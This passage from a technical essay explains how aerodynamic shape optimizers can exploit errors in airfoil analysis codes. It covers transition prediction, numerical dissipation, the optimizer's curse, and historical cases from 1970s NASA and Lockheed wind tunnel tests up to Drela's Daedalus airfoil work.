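# Airfoil and wing optimization that exploits weaknesses of the analysis code

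## Background: how a computer analyses and optimizes an airfoil

Aerodynamic shape optimization uses numerical search to design wings and other bodies exposed to airflow. One program, the analysis code, takes a shape and flight conditions and computes lift, drag and pressures. Another program, the optimizer, repeatedly changes the shape to improve one of those numbers. Engineers have coupled the two since the 1970s, and some of the resulting shapes perform well in the analysis code but worse in a wind tunnel, in a more complete code or at a slightly different speed. Understanding why requires some aerodynamics and a fairly close look at what the codes leave out.

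### The airfoil and the air around it

An airfoil is the cross-section of a wing. Air flowing past it exerts a force, which engineers split into lift, at right angles to the oncoming air, and drag, along it. To compare wings of different sizes, they divide the lift L and drag D per unit of span by qc, where c is the chord (the distance from leading to trailing edge) and q = ½ρV² is the dynamic pressure of air with density ρ and speed V. This gives the lift coefficient L/(qc) and the drag coefficient D/(qc). Drag coefficients are small, so engineers count them in units of 0.0001, called drag counts. In an example from *XFOIL 6.5 User Primer* (Drela, 1995), the manual of a widely used airfoil code, a standard shape named NACA 4412 at 3 degrees to the oncoming air has a lift coefficient of 0.80 and a drag coefficient of 0.0082, or 82 drag counts.

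The Reynolds number, Vc/ν, where ν is the air's kinematic viscosity, measures how large inertial forces in the flow are relative to viscous forces. It is 500,000 in Drela's example and tens of millions on an airliner's wing. The Mach number is V divided by the speed of sound.

Friction acts mostly in the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to the surface. This layer starts out smooth, or laminar, and becomes turbulent further back, a change called transition. A turbulent layer produces more friction, so a long laminar stretch means low drag. But a laminar layer cannot flow far against rising pressure. It may separate from the surface, become turbulent and reattach, enclosing a pocket of slow air called a separation bubble. The mixing that closes the bubble adds drag. Bubbles are important on sailplanes and wind turbines, which have low Reynolds numbers.

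At higher speeds the air over the wing can become supersonic while the airplane is still subsonic. Mason (2006), in *Transonic Aerodynamics of Airfoils and Wings*, places this transonic range between about Mach 0.6 or 0.7 and Mach 1.2, and nearly all airliners cruise in it. The supersonic region usually ends in a shock wave, a thin front across which the pressure jumps and the air slows down. The shock causes wave drag, and the pressure jump also thickens the boundary layer, which adds viscous drag. Both kinds of drag climb steeply past a certain Mach number, which Mason defines as the point where the drag coefficient grows by 0.10 per unit of Mach number, or 10 counts per 0.01. A designer can shape an airfoil so that the flow slows without a shock, but Mason notes that this usually works at only one combination of Mach number and lift.

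### What each kind of code leaves out

The Navier–Stokes equations describe all of this. Solving them down to the smallest turbulent eddy takes far too much computation for routine design, so practical codes solve simpler equations.

The oldest transonic codes assume that a thin airfoil disturbs the oncoming air only slightly. Researchers struggled for years to solve even this small-disturbance equation, because it changes type within one flow. In subsonic air a disturbance spreads in all directions, but in supersonic air it spreads only downstream. Around 1970 Earll Murman and Julian Cole solved the equation with a program that checked whether the flow at each grid point was subsonic or supersonic. At subsonic points it computed the change in the flow from neighbours on both sides, and at supersonic points it used only upstream neighbours. Shocks then appeared in the solution on their own.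 Antony Jameson heard Murman present the scheme in January 1970, programmed it and went on to the full potential equation, which drops the assumption of slight disturbance but still treats the air as free of viscosity and rotation. Full potential codes are still in use. *Inexact Adjoint Gradients and Directional Tolerances for Full-Potential Airfoil Optimization* (2026) builds an optimization method on one.

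Potential codes get shocks somewhat wrong. Air loses total pressure when it crosses a real shock, and the Euler equations, the most complete equations for air without viscosity, can represent this loss, but a potential flow cannot. Mason compared small-disturbance potential, full potential and Euler results for the NACA 0012, a standard symmetric airfoil, at Mach 0.75 and 2 degrees angle of attack. The two potential results were close to each other, but both had a stronger shock, further aft, than the Euler result. Agreement between two codes is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate when both omit the same physics.

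All three models are inviscid, meaning they leave out friction and the boundary layer. In two dimensions, the only physical drag they can predict is wave drag. They also do not penalize a pressure rise so steep that the boundary layer would separate from a real wing.

A code can account for viscosity with little computation by solving simplified equations for the boundary layer and coupling them to an inviscid outer flow. The outer flow sets the pressure along the boundary layer, the boundary layer pushes the outer flow away from the surface, and the code solves for both together. Mark Drela of MIT wrote two codes of this kind that appear often in the literature, XFOIL and MSES. For the outer flow, XFOIL uses a panel method, which covers the surface with small vortex sheets and suits low speeds. MSES uses the Euler equations and can therefore handle shocks. XFOIL took about ten seconds per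 case on a 1995 workstation, and about half a second in tests for *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for aerodynamic optimizers. Drela writes in the XFOIL manual that accuracy drops near stall, when flow separates widely and lift stops rising, and that "shocked flows cannot be predicted with any certainty".

RANS codes, named after the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes equations, compute the average viscous flow throughout a grid. They use a turbulence model to approximate the effect of the eddies. These codes represent shocks, boundary layers and their interaction, but the turbulence model in its usual form does not predict where transition occurs. *Derivative-free optimization is competitive for aerodynamic design optimization in moderate dimensions* (Plaban, Bachman and Renganathan, 2025) describes a typical set-up for a transonic airfoil, which uses the open-source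 code SU2, the one-equation Spalart–Allmaras turbulence model and a grid of 22,800 cells. The grid includes 26 thin layers at the wall, the first about a hundredth of a millimetre high.

### Predicting transition: the e^N method

XFOIL and MSES do predict transition, by a method that A. M. O. Smith and Gamberoni in the United States and J. L. van Ingen in Delft devised independently in 1956. A laminar boundary layer carries tiny waves, set off by noise, vibration or turbulence in the oncoming air. Linear stability theory gives the growth rate of a wave from its frequency, the local Reynolds number and the velocity profile, meaning the way the speed rises from zero at the wall to its full value outside. The calculation follows each frequency from the point x₀ where its wave, with amplitude a₀, begins to grow, and adds up the growth:

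n(x) = ln(a/a₀) = ∫ (growth rate) dx, from x₀ to x.

N is the largest value of n over all frequencies at a given position. The method predicts transition where N reaches a critical value, usually about 9. At N = 9, the most amplified wave has grown by a factor of e⁹, or roughly 8,100.

The critical N of 9 comes from fitting experiments rather than from theory, and the fit depends on every step of the calculation. In *The eN method for transition prediction*, van Ingen (2008) applied three generations of his method to the same flat-plate experiment. Transition began at N = 7.8 with the stability data of 1956, at 9.2 with those of 1965 and at 8.2 with his latest. He concludes that users must recalibrate whenever they change any component. He also considers it a fundamental weakness that N measures how much a wave has grown rather than how large it is, so the critical value has to vary with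 the disturbances already in the air. The XFOIL manual suggests 12 to 14 for a sailplane, 9 for an average wind tunnel and 4 to 8 for a dirty one.

XFOIL simplifies the calculation by tracking the envelope N directly instead of following the separate frequencies. This matches the full method only if the shape of the velocity profile stays constant along the surface. Drela judges the difference to be typically no larger than the uncertainty in choosing the critical N, but an optimizer may well produce atypical airfoils. The method also covers only one route to turbulence, leaving out the crosswise instability of swept wings and the early transition caused by rough surfaces.

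### Why a grid adds dissipation

A grid-based code knows the flow only at separate points and replaces slopes by differences between neighbours. Take a quantity u on points a distance h apart. The upwind difference, which uses the point itself and its upstream neighbour, equals

(uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)/h = u′ − (h/2)u″ + smaller terms.

The term in u″ has the mathematical form of viscosity. A code written to solve an equation without viscosity therefore solves one with a small amount of it, called numerical dissipation, which is proportional to the grid spacing.

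Programmers accept the much larger error that an upwind difference has on smooth flow because a central difference, taken from both neighbours, produces ripples wherever the flow changes abruptly. Drela faced the same trade-off in XFOIL's boundary layer equations. The more accurate scheme overshoots at transition, while the stable one is first-order accurate, so halving the spacing only halves the error. In his 1994 lectures *Optimum Aerodynamic Design via Boundary Control*, Jameson describes adding artificial dissipative terms to a potential code to bias the differences upwind.

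Dissipation smears a shock over several grid points and removes energy from the flow, which the code computes as drag. A two-dimensional inviscid flow without shocks has zero drag, but a code on a finite grid computes some. This spurious drag shrinks on finer grids. Diskin, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Grid Convergence for Turbulent Flows*, ran three RANS codes with the same turbulence model on successively finer grids around the NACA 0012, and the solutions appeared to converge to the same answer. But an optimization needs many solutions, so it tends to use coarser grids, where the spurious drag is larger and varies from one shape to the next.

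### The optimization loop

An optimizer needs the shape as a list of numbers, the design variables. Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, added sine waves to the surface of an existing airfoil: variable number k set the height of a wave with k half-periods along one side, so that more variables allowed finer ripples. The optimizer also needs an objective, often drag at a fixed lift, and constraints such as a minimum thickness at the spar. In symbols, it must

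minimize J(u, x) subject to R(u, x) = 0 and g(x) ≤ 0,

where x stands for the design variables, u for the computed flow, J for the objective and g for the constraints. R = 0 denotes the equations of the analysis code. The real flow appears nowhere in this statement.

Gradient methods calculate how J changes when each variable changes a little, then move all the variables together in a direction that lowers J, and repeat. Drela stopped when a further step reduced drag by less than half a drag count. The obvious way to get the gradient is by finite differences, which means changing one variable at a time and rerunning the code to find the change in drag. With 100 variables, each gradient takes 101 flow solutions.

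The adjoint method, which Jameson brought to transonic design, needs about two. A change δx in the shape alters the objective directly and through the flow:

δJ = J_u δu + J_x δx,

where subscripts mark derivatives. Since the flow must still satisfy the code's equations, R_u δu + R_x δx = 0. Subtracting this second relation, multiplied by a vector ψ yet to be chosen, gives

δJ = (J_u − ψᵀR_u) δu + (J_x − ψᵀR_x) δx.

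If ψ is chosen so that the bracket before δu is zero, the change in the flow drops out, and the flow doesn't have to be recomputed for each variable. Finding ψ requires solving one linear system, which takes about as much computation as one more flow solution. MSES similarly avoids recomputing the flow by reusing a matrix that its solver has already factored, which let Drela use hundreds of design variables on a modest workstation.

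An adjoint derived from the discretized equations gives the exact gradient of the computed drag, which includes numerical errors. The gradient is no longer exact if the solver stops early. *Inexact Adjoint Gradients and Directional Tolerances for Full-Potential Airfoil Optimization* shows that, for one class of equations, the error in the gradient is at most a weighted sum of the amounts by which the flow and adjoint equations remain unsatisfied.

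Genetic algorithms don't use slopes. They keep a population of shapes, compute the drag of each, discard the worse ones, and make new shapes by recombining and randomly altering the rest. They can therefore cross jumps and ripples in the computed drag that would stop a gradient method, but they can also settle in a narrow dip that exists only in the code. *A Discrete Adjoint Gas-Kinetic Scheme for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization* (2026) notes that the computation required by gradient-free methods in general grows quickly with the number of variables. Plaban and colleagues are more hopeful about another gradient-free method, Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the shapes analysed so far and uses it to choose the next. They found gradient-free methods competitive with adjoint-based ones on problems with 4 to 32 variables.

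### Four gaps between the score and the airplane

An optimizer can lower its score without improving the airplane because the two may part company at four places.

The objective may not express the real need. Jameson had to penalize departures from a chosen pressure distribution, because otherwise the best shape was a flat plate with no lift and no drag. Drela encountered a less obvious problem with an airfoil for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. Minimizing drag at a single lift coefficient produced a bump under the separation bubble that helped only near that lift coefficient. He held that the optimizer had correctly solved the wrong problem. A more accurate code would not have helped, so the designer has to restate the problem.

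The equations may also differ from the real flow. Jameson redesigned an airfoil for Mach 0.72 with his potential code and cut its drag from 191 counts to 1 in eight cycles, but this drag excludes friction. His equations also omit boundary-layer separation, which a steeper pressure rise at the rear could cause, so he checked separately that the rise had not steepened. Refining the grid cannot remove such differences. That requires a more complete model or an experiment.

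The computed numbers may differ from the true solution of the equations. According to the XFOIL manual, using too few panels around a separation bubble can make the drag significantly wrong and the plot of lift against drag ragged. Finer grids and tighter convergence reduce these errors.

Engineers add a last source of error when they replace the analysis code with a surrogate model, a fast approximation fitted to the code's output. NeuralFoil, a neural network trained to reproduce XFOIL's results, analyses an airfoil in about a millisecond. Its average drag error against XFOIL can be as low as 0.37 percent while the flow stays attached to the surface. But when Fazliani and colleagues searched for the highest ratio of lift to drag, the predicted ratio for the best design was off by about 9 percent. They attribute this partly to dividing lift by drag, which amplifies errors, and partly to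 designs at the edge of the region where the network is reliable. Rerunning the best design in XFOIL reveals this discrepancy but not XFOIL's own errors.

If an optimized airfoil performs worse than predicted in a wind tunnel, engineers need further computations to find the cause. Repeating the computation on a finer grid isolates the numerical error, and computing the drag at nearby speeds and lift values shows whether the objective was too narrow.

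### Selection among errors

Choosing the best of many imperfect estimates produces a false gain even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose 1,000 designs all have a true drag of exactly 100 counts, and the code adds to each an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 counts. The optimizer picks the design with the lowest computed drag. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, of extreme values in normal samples, give a formula for how far the most extreme of n draws lies from the mean, in standard deviations:

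(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

For n = 1,000 this is 3.24, so the best computed drag is expected to be near 100 − 2 × 3.24 = 93.5 counts, an apparent gain of 6.5 counts with no real gain. The apparent gain would be about 3 counts with ten designs and nearly 10 with a million.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on business decisions. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, which applies to drag as follows. Suppose the error (computed drag minus true drag) averages zero for any given design. Design A has the lowest computed drag, and design B has the lowest true drag. A's computed drag is therefore no higher than B's, and its true drag is no lower, so A's error is no higher than B's. Which design is B does not depend on the errors, so B's error averages zero. A's error must then average zero or less, which means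 that its computed drag is, on average, at or below its true drag.

The effect is weaker when the designs really differ. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations, but it falls to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* the paper (2007) gives the 0.54, replacing an earlier 0.22. Errors shared by all the designs also weaken the effect, because a code that overstates every drag by 5 counts still ranks the shapes correctly. Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy and moving it towards the value expected beforehand. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, which is hard to answer for an airfoil code.

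The example also understates the problem by treating the code's errors as random. An analysis code is normally deterministic: the same shape on the same grid returns the same drag. Similar shapes usually have similar errors, so the errors are systematic and have slopes that a search can follow. Let the true drag near a good airfoil be D₀ + ½kx², where x is a single design variable, and let the code's error be −gx. The computed drag is lowest at x = g/k, where it is g²/(2k) below D₀. The true drag there is above D₀ by the same amount, whereas in the random example the chosen design was no worse than the others. Systematic errors of this kind also accumulate faster, because they add up over the design variables. With independent random errors, the false gain grows no faster than √(2 ln n), a bound given in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. If each of 20 variables contributes half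 a count of systematic error to the false gain, the optimized airfoil's computed drag is 10 counts lower than the original's, and its true drag is 10 counts higher.

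## The first optimized transonic airfoils and their wind tunnel tests, 1974 to 1979

Early attempts to optimize airfoils numerically relied on linear theory at supersonic speeds and Newtonian theory at hypersonic ones, and neither theory works in transonic flow. In *An Assessment of Airfoil Design by Numerical Optimization* (1974), Hicks, Murman and Vanderplaats of NASA's Ames Research Center used a small-disturbance code based on Murman and Cole's scheme. Vanderplaats supplied the optimizer, a general-purpose program called CONMIN. Joining the two programs and solving a first test case took less than four hours of labour.

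All the airfoils were symmetric and produced no lift, and the computation ignored viscosity, so almost all the computed drag was wave drag. The design speeds were Mach 0.8, 0.85 and 1.3. The design variables were the four or seven coefficients of a polynomial that described the thickness along the chord, with a square-root term to give a rounded nose.

CONMIN estimated the gradient of the drag by finite differences, then changed the coefficients in a direction that lowered the drag until the drag stopped falling or the shape reached a limit. At a limit, it calculated a new direction that lowered the drag without crossing the limit. Each round took one flow solution per coefficient to find the gradient and about three more to move the coefficients. A design usually needed fewer than 15 rounds, so one with seven coefficients usually took no more than about 150 flow solutions, or about three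 minutes on a CDC 7600 mainframe.

As a first check, the team started the search from an airfoil that another technique had already made shock-free at Mach 0.8. The optimizer tried three changes and returned the same airfoil. That airfoil had a computed drag of 7 counts, but a later run on the same problem, from a different starting shape, found one with 3. The check therefore showed only that the search would stop at a good airfoil, even when better ones existed.

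### Thinner airfoils and extra limits

The main series of runs at Mach 0.8 began with an arbitrary airfoil that had 83 counts of drag. With no limits on the shape, the optimizer removed practically all of it by making the airfoil thinner. A thin airfoil disturbs the air less, and the problem did not include the fuel, the spar or the structural weight that make thickness valuable.

Hicks and colleagues therefore added limits one at a time. They measured the room inside the airfoil by its "volume" V, which they defined as the enclosed area divided by the thickness-to-chord ratio of the starting airfoil. The table shows some of the results.

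| Limits on the airfoil | Drag (counts) | V |
|---|---|---|
| Starting airfoil | 83 | 0.721 |
| V at least 0.6 | 3 | 0.645 |
| V at least 0.7; thickness at least 12.5% of chord, at 41% chord | 2 | higher than at the start |
| V at least 0.7; thickness at least 12.5% of chord, at 51% chord | 28 | 0.789 |
| V at least 0.65; thickness at least 12.5% of chord, at 41% chord; rear pressure limit | 8 | 0.782 |

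The best airfoil of the study had 2 counts of drag, almost no shock, and more internal volume than the starting shape. When the thickness requirement was moved rearward by a tenth of the chord, the shock returned and the drag was 28 counts. When the team constrained only the volume, requiring at least 0.7, the optimizer also stopped at an airfoil with a shock.

Adding a limit only removes shapes from consideration, so it can never reduce the lowest drag available. If the result improves anyway, the earlier search must have stopped too soon. The same thing happened in another pair of runs. Set to maximize volume with at most 10 counts of drag, the optimizer returned an airfoil with V = 0.656, smaller than the one it had started from. With a thickness requirement added at 51 percent of the chord, it returned one with V = 0.756 and 9 counts. The second airfoil satisfied all the limits of the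 first problem, so the first search had missed it. When the team moved the thickness requirement to 41 percent, the search diverged.

Hicks and colleagues suspected that the drag either had many local minima or hardly changed over large regions of the design space. The runs at Mach 1.3 support the second possibility, because two different starting airfoils led to very different final shapes with nearly the same drag. That drag was also close to that of the best shape in linear theory. When many shapes have the same computed drag, which one is best in real air depends on effects the code omits, and the optimizer's choice among them depends on little more than where it started.

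Poor searching is a different fault from exploiting an error in the analysis code, but it can hide such an error, because an optimizer that stops early stays too close to familiar shapes to exploit it much. The engineers of 1974 had at most seven variables and a search that often stalled, and both limits gave them some protection.

### Constraints in place of missing physics

The rear pressure limit in the last row of the table, unlike the limits on volume and thickness, is meant to prevent boundary layer separation, which an inviscid code does not model. Air slows down and its pressure rises as it approaches the trailing edge. If the pressure rises too much, the boundary layer of a real wing separates, which reduces lift and adds a great deal of drag.

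Hicks and colleagues compensated for this by limiting the pressure coefficient, which is the local pressure minus the pressure of the oncoming air, divided by the dynamic pressure q. They required it to stay at or below 0.2 in the subsonic region over the rear of the airfoil, because experiments had shown that about 0.2 was the practical maximum near the trailing edge for flow that stays attached. They also allowed a slightly blunt trailing edge, which accounts for nearly all of the 8 counts of drag in the result.

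Under the new limit, a value taken from wind tunnel experience, the optimizer reshaped the rear 55 percent of the chord. In the run that produced the shock-free airfoil, most of the change had been in the front half. The new airfoil also had almost no supersonic region.

Applying a limit like this needs no further flow solutions, but the limit is only as reliable as the experience it is based on. The value of 0.2 came from airfoils that people had designed, with pressures that rose in the ways those designers favoured. It limits the final pressure but not how steeply the pressure rises to that value, and a steep rise can also separate the boundary layer. An optimizer with enough freedom could therefore satisfy the limit with a shape on which the flow separates.

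In *Airfoil Section Drag Reduction at Transonic Speeds by Numerical Optimization*, Hicks, Vanderplaats and colleagues (1975) switched to lifting airfoils and a more complete model, a full potential code. They reshaped the upper surfaces of four existing airfoils using only four variables. On an airfoil 13 percent thick, at Mach 0.7, the optimizer cut the computed drag to about a quarter of its original value. A limit on the enclosed area stopped it from thinning the airfoil further.

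Hicks and colleagues then recomputed the drag of the old and new airfoils with a correction for a turbulent boundary layer. The correction adds the layer's displacement thickness, the distance by which it pushes the outer flow away from the surface, to the shape of the airfoil and solves for the outer flow again. The drag saving became smaller but remained substantial, as it did on the other two airfoils they checked this way, so part of the gain existed only in the inviscid code. The correction assumed that the layer stays on the surface, so it could not predict separation caused by the shock. To judge that risk, they again relied on a rule of thumb, noting that the air met the shock at no more than about Mach 1.2, which they considered slow enough to be safe.

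### Drag at neighbouring speeds

The shock-free airfoil of 1974 had 2 counts of drag at Mach 0.80, the only speed at which the optimizer had computed the flow. When Hicks and colleagues computed the flow at other speeds, they found that drag began to increase slightly at about Mach 0.76, a gradual rise called drag creep. Above Mach 0.80, the drag rose steeply. An airliner with such a wing would lose efficiency whenever it flew a little faster than planned.

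To limit the steep drag rise, the team required that the drag at Mach 0.81 exceed the drag at Mach 0.80 by no more than 15 counts. This limit was looser than the 10 counts per 0.01 of Mach number at which the steep rise begins in Mason's definition, but the drag curve still improved. The new airfoil had a weak shock at Mach 0.80, yet its computed drag there was the same as that of the shock-free airfoil. The shock added almost no drag because the losses in a weak shock grow roughly with the cube of its strength.

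The optimizer had therefore made the first airfoil shock-free for no measurable benefit, and this worsened its performance at Mach 0.81. A year later, Hicks and colleagues wrote that shock-free airfoils often perform worse away from their design speed than airfoils with a weak shock. Their four variables made shock-free shapes hard to reach, but they did not consider this a serious drawback.

Drag creep remained, and Hicks and Vanderplaats (1977) removed it in the same way in *Application of Numerical Optimization to the Design of Supercritical Airfoils without Drag-Creep*. A supercritical airfoil is designed to fly efficiently with a region of supersonic air above it. Hicks and Vanderplaats minimized the drag at the design Mach number and set an upper limit on the drag at a second one. This doubled the computing time, which they thought was worthwhile. Limits at two speeds don't restrict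 the drag at the speeds in between, and later multipoint designs had extra drag there.

The 1974 study also checked the code in two ways. On a different grid spacing, the shock-free airfoil had nearly the same pressures and exactly the same drag, so numerical error was probably not the source of the low drag figure. The second check used a full potential code, which solves a slightly better set of equations. Most of the pressures agreed well, but the second code showed a weak shock near 65 percent of the chord. A shock had also appeared when the speed changed slightly. The airfoil was still a good one, but neither code could show whether the boundary layer would stay attached.

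### A redesigned upper surface in the wind tunnel

In *Analysis of a theoretically optimized transonic airfoil*, Lores, Burdges and Shrewsbury (1978) of Lockheed-Georgia started with a conventional airfoil and had an optimizer redesign its upper surface for better performance in supercritical flow. The analysis code solved the full potential equation without viscosity. They tested the result in a transonic wind tunnel and compared it with the original airfoil and with a version of the original on which an optimizer had reshaped only the leading edge.

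The new leading edge performed as expected. The new upper surface delivered only some of the predicted improvement.

The missing viscosity was the obvious explanation, so Lores and colleagues repeated the calculation with a full potential code that included a viscous correction. The results agreed fairly well with the measurements for the original airfoil, but the code did not compute the drag of the redesigned one accurately. The second finding is more important, because even a cautious engineer in 1978 who had checked the viscous code on the original airfoil would have found it satisfactory and then approved the new design using a wrong drag figure.

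Some arithmetic shows why a good result on the starting shape offers so little protection. Let e stand for a code's error on a given shape, computed drag minus true drag. Then

computed saving = true saving + e(original) − e(optimized).

Testing the code on the original airfoil shows that its drag error there is small, but does not directly measure its error on the optimized airfoil. If the code is exactly right about the original and 15 counts too low for the optimized airfoil, a computed saving of 20 counts is a true saving of 5. The two errors are also unlikely to be alike, because the optimizer selected only the optimized shape for its computed drag, and such selection favours shapes whose drag the code understates. The accuracy of the computed saving depends on how the error changes from one shape to the next, which a test on a single shape cannot measure. *An Assessment of a Modified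 Potential Flow Code* (Hicks, 1982) later examined this question for slightly altered supercritical airfoils.

It is less clear why optimizing the leading edge worked and optimizing the upper surface did not. One possible explanation is that a leading-edge change affects a smaller part of the airfoil, so the optimizer had less freedom to move towards shapes the code handles badly. Another is that the upper surface of a supercritical airfoil carries most of the supersonic region, any shock at its end, and the pressure rise behind it, where the boundary layer is most likely to separate. Either would account for the result, and a comparison of three airfoils cannot distinguish between them.

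### Target pressures in place of drag

Lockheed-Georgia's next project shows what the company had learned. Srokowski, Lores and Weed (1981), in *Numerical Aircraft Design Using 3-D Transonic Analysis with Optimization*, designed a wing for a proposed derivative of the C-141B, a military transport, and they refused to use computed drag as the objective because it was too inaccurate. The engineers drew up a desirable pressure distribution for the wing instead, and the optimizer minimized the distance from it:

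J = √[ Σ (Cp − Cp,target)² / N ],

where Cp is the computed pressure coefficient at each of N points on the surface.

Matching target pressures is safer than minimizing drag in two ways. First, pressure drag is the small difference between large forward and backward forces on the surface, so modest errors in pressure can produce a large relative error in drag. This cancellation does not affect the pressures themselves. Second, the objective cannot fall below zero, so the optimizer has nothing more to gain once it has matched the target pressures, whereas one that minimizes drag can go on indefinitely exploiting errors that lower the computed drag. However, the engineers have to know beforehand which pressures are good, and Srokowski and colleagues wrote that the method needed skilled aerodynamicists for that reason.

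Even with this objective, errors in the analysis code misled the team. They first used an extended small-disturbance code, which they had compared with measurements on the existing C-141 wing. With a correction for viscosity, its results had agreed well with the measured strength and position of the shock but poorly with the pressures near the leading edge. The team attributed the poor agreement partly to inaccuracies in the wind tunnel model and partly to small-disturbance theory. The optimizer then produced a wing whose computed pressures were close to the targets, but a full potential code gave completely different pressures for the same wing. Assuming that the full potential code was right, the team concluded that the small-disturbance code had entirely mispredicted the flow at the leading edge of the optimized wing.

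They repeated the optimization with the full potential code and adjusted the result by hand. On this second wing the two codes agreed well. The small-disturbance code was thus accurate for this wing but badly wrong for the first, which had the same size and purpose and which the code had helped to design. The errors were also in the region where the comparison with the C-141 had already shown a discrepancy. A partial mismatch on the starting shape deserves more attention when an optimizer is about to change that part of the wing.

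The team designed the second wing for a lift coefficient of 0.60 at Mach 0.80, but in the wind tunnel its drag began to rise steeply before it reached that condition. They settled for 0.56 at Mach 0.78. At this condition the estimated fuel consumption of the whole aircraft still met the target, 36 percent below the C-141B's, although much of that reduction came from lighter materials, newer engines and other changes besides the wing.

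Srokowski and colleagues gave two reasons for the shortfall. In the concave region under the rear of the wing, the boundary layer had thickened and probably separated, which the codes did not model. The model had also twisted under the air loads, because it was long and slender and a channel cut for 140 pressure tubes had weakened it further. When the team included the estimated twist in the calculation, the computed lift came much closer to the measurements. Hicks (1981), in *Transonic Wing Design Using Potential-Flow Codes*, similarly observed that in another test of a wing without a fuselage, bending under load affected the agreement with theory more than the corrections for viscosity did. A disappointing wind tunnel result is therefore not always due to the analysis code, because the model under load may differ from the optimized shape.

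The team kept engineers involved at every stage of the final procedure because it did not consider the computation of separation and transition "sufficiently reliable to permit hands-off design".

### Tests with better results

Other tests of the period supported the method. At Ames, engineers used a transonic potential code and a linear one to optimize a swept wing with segmented flaps along its front and rear edges. *Computational wing optimization and comparisons with experiment for a semi-span wing model* reports that a test in the 14-foot transonic tunnel verified the procedure. The optimizer could change only the flap angles, so it could not produce an unfamiliar surface. This limited how much it could improve or worsen the wing.

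Johnson and Hicks (1979), in *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils*, tested the remedy for drag creep in a two-by-two-foot wind tunnel at Ames. They compared a starting airfoil, a version optimized at one Mach number, and a version optimized at one Mach number with a drag limit at another. They concluded that optimization can produce an airfoil with low drag at its design speed and no drag increase at lower speeds. Adding a second design speed corrects the problem given to the optimizer but adds no physics to the analysis code, so it would not have helped with the drag error that Lores and colleagues found.

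The strongest counterexample is a pair of new wings for the A-7, an American attack aircraft. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of wings with specified pressure distributions* describes how an optimizer shaped them using a three-dimensional potential code. Engineers tested both wings and the existing one in the 11-foot transonic tunnel at Ames, and the new wings met all of their performance goals. As in the Lockheed transport project, the optimizer matched chosen pressures rather than minimizing drag, so the design drew on the aerodynamicists' judgement from the start. The measurements differed from the predictions when shocks were strong, which is where potential codes are least accurate.

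## The Daedalus airfoil: bumps placed under the separation bubble

In 1974, Hicks and his colleagues had at most seven design variables and a code that did not model the boundary layer. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (1998), Drela used up to 90 variables and a code that computes separation bubbles. He started from the DAE-11, an airfoil he had designed in 1987 for the Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft from MIT intended to fly 69 miles from Crete to the Greek mainland.

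*Low-Reynolds-Number Airfoil Design for the M.I.T. Daedalus Prototype* (Drela, 1988) describes the design of the DAE-11's predecessors. A good athlete can sustain about 3 watts per kilogram of body weight, so the aircraft needed a lift-to-drag ratio of at least 40. The wing sections produced 40 percent of the total drag on the prototype, the Light Eagle. Drela shaped them largely by inverse design, in which the designer specifies the pressures along the surface and a program computes a shape that produces them.

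Drela accepted about 6 percent more drag in the Light Eagle's main airfoil, the DAI 1335, than an ideal pressure distribution would have allowed, because the ideal distribution was too sensitive to surface flaws. A blunt nose, which was easier to carve accurately from foam, added about another 3 percent. An optimizer that minimizes drag will remove such margins unless the designer includes them in the problem. In 1988 Drela considered formal optimization "nearly useless in practice", mainly because designers cannot put reliable numbers on requirements such as ease of manufacture. Computing time was a lesser obstacle, and ten years later it had largely stopped being one.

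### How a separation bubble adds drag

An airfoil's drag equals the momentum missing from the air in its wake. Let u be the air speed just outside the boundary layer, ρ the density and θ the momentum thickness, defined so that ρu²θ is the momentum the layer has lost. Along the surface this loss grows according to

d(ρu²θ)/dx = τ − ρuδ* du/dx,

where τ is the friction at the wall and δ* is the displacement thickness, which in a bubble is roughly the distance of the separated layer from the wall. Friction inside a bubble is small. At the rear of the bubble, where the flow becomes turbulent and reattaches, the outer speed drops abruptly by Δu, so the loss jumps by about ρuδ*Δu.

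A bubble adds more drag when the separated layer is further from the wall at transition. The slow air trapped underneath has to mix with the faster air above before the flow can reattach, and this mixing turns energy into heat. Earlier transition shortens the bubble, but if transition comes too early, friction from the long turbulent layer behind it adds more drag than the shorter bubble saves. The best position for transition is usually close to the point where the laminar layer separates, and this position moves as the angle of attack changes. In 1988 Drela described the designer's task as keeping transition near the best position over as much of the operating range as possible.

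### The problem given to the optimizer

The analysis code was MSES, and an interactive program, LINDOP, used the derivatives MSES computed to choose the next change of shape. LINDOP also displayed the change's predicted effect at every operating point in the problem, so the user could see any bad effects in advance.

The optimizer moved each surface of the airfoil outward or inward by

Δn(s) = Σ Gₖ (1/k) sin(kπs/S),

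where s is the distance along the surface, S is its total length and the amplitudes Gₖ are the design variables. The factor 1/k gives all the waves the same maximum slope. In theory this does not affect the optimum, but it made the search behave much better. With 40 waves, the smallest humps are a fortieth as long as the surface.

With 40 variables and only the lift fixed, the airfoil soon became very thin and its trailing edge took on a shape that nobody could build. Drela expected this. He arrived at a workable set of constraints after several attempts:

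| Quantity held fixed | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lift coefficient | 1.25 | Design condition in flight |
| Thickness at 33% of chord | 12.8% of chord | Room for the main spar |
| Thickness at 90% of chord | 1.4% of chord | Room for the rear spar |
| Trailing-edge angle | 6.25° | Prevents an unbuildable edge |
| Leading-edge angle | 180° | Prevents a sharp, chisel-like nose |
| Pitching moment coefficient | −0.133 | Limits the twisting load on the wing |

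The last constraint was needed because the optimizer kept making the pitching moment more negative, which would have required a heavier structure. The lift constraint fixes the angle of attack, and each of the others removes one degree of freedom, so 45 waves leave 40 free variables.

### One operating point

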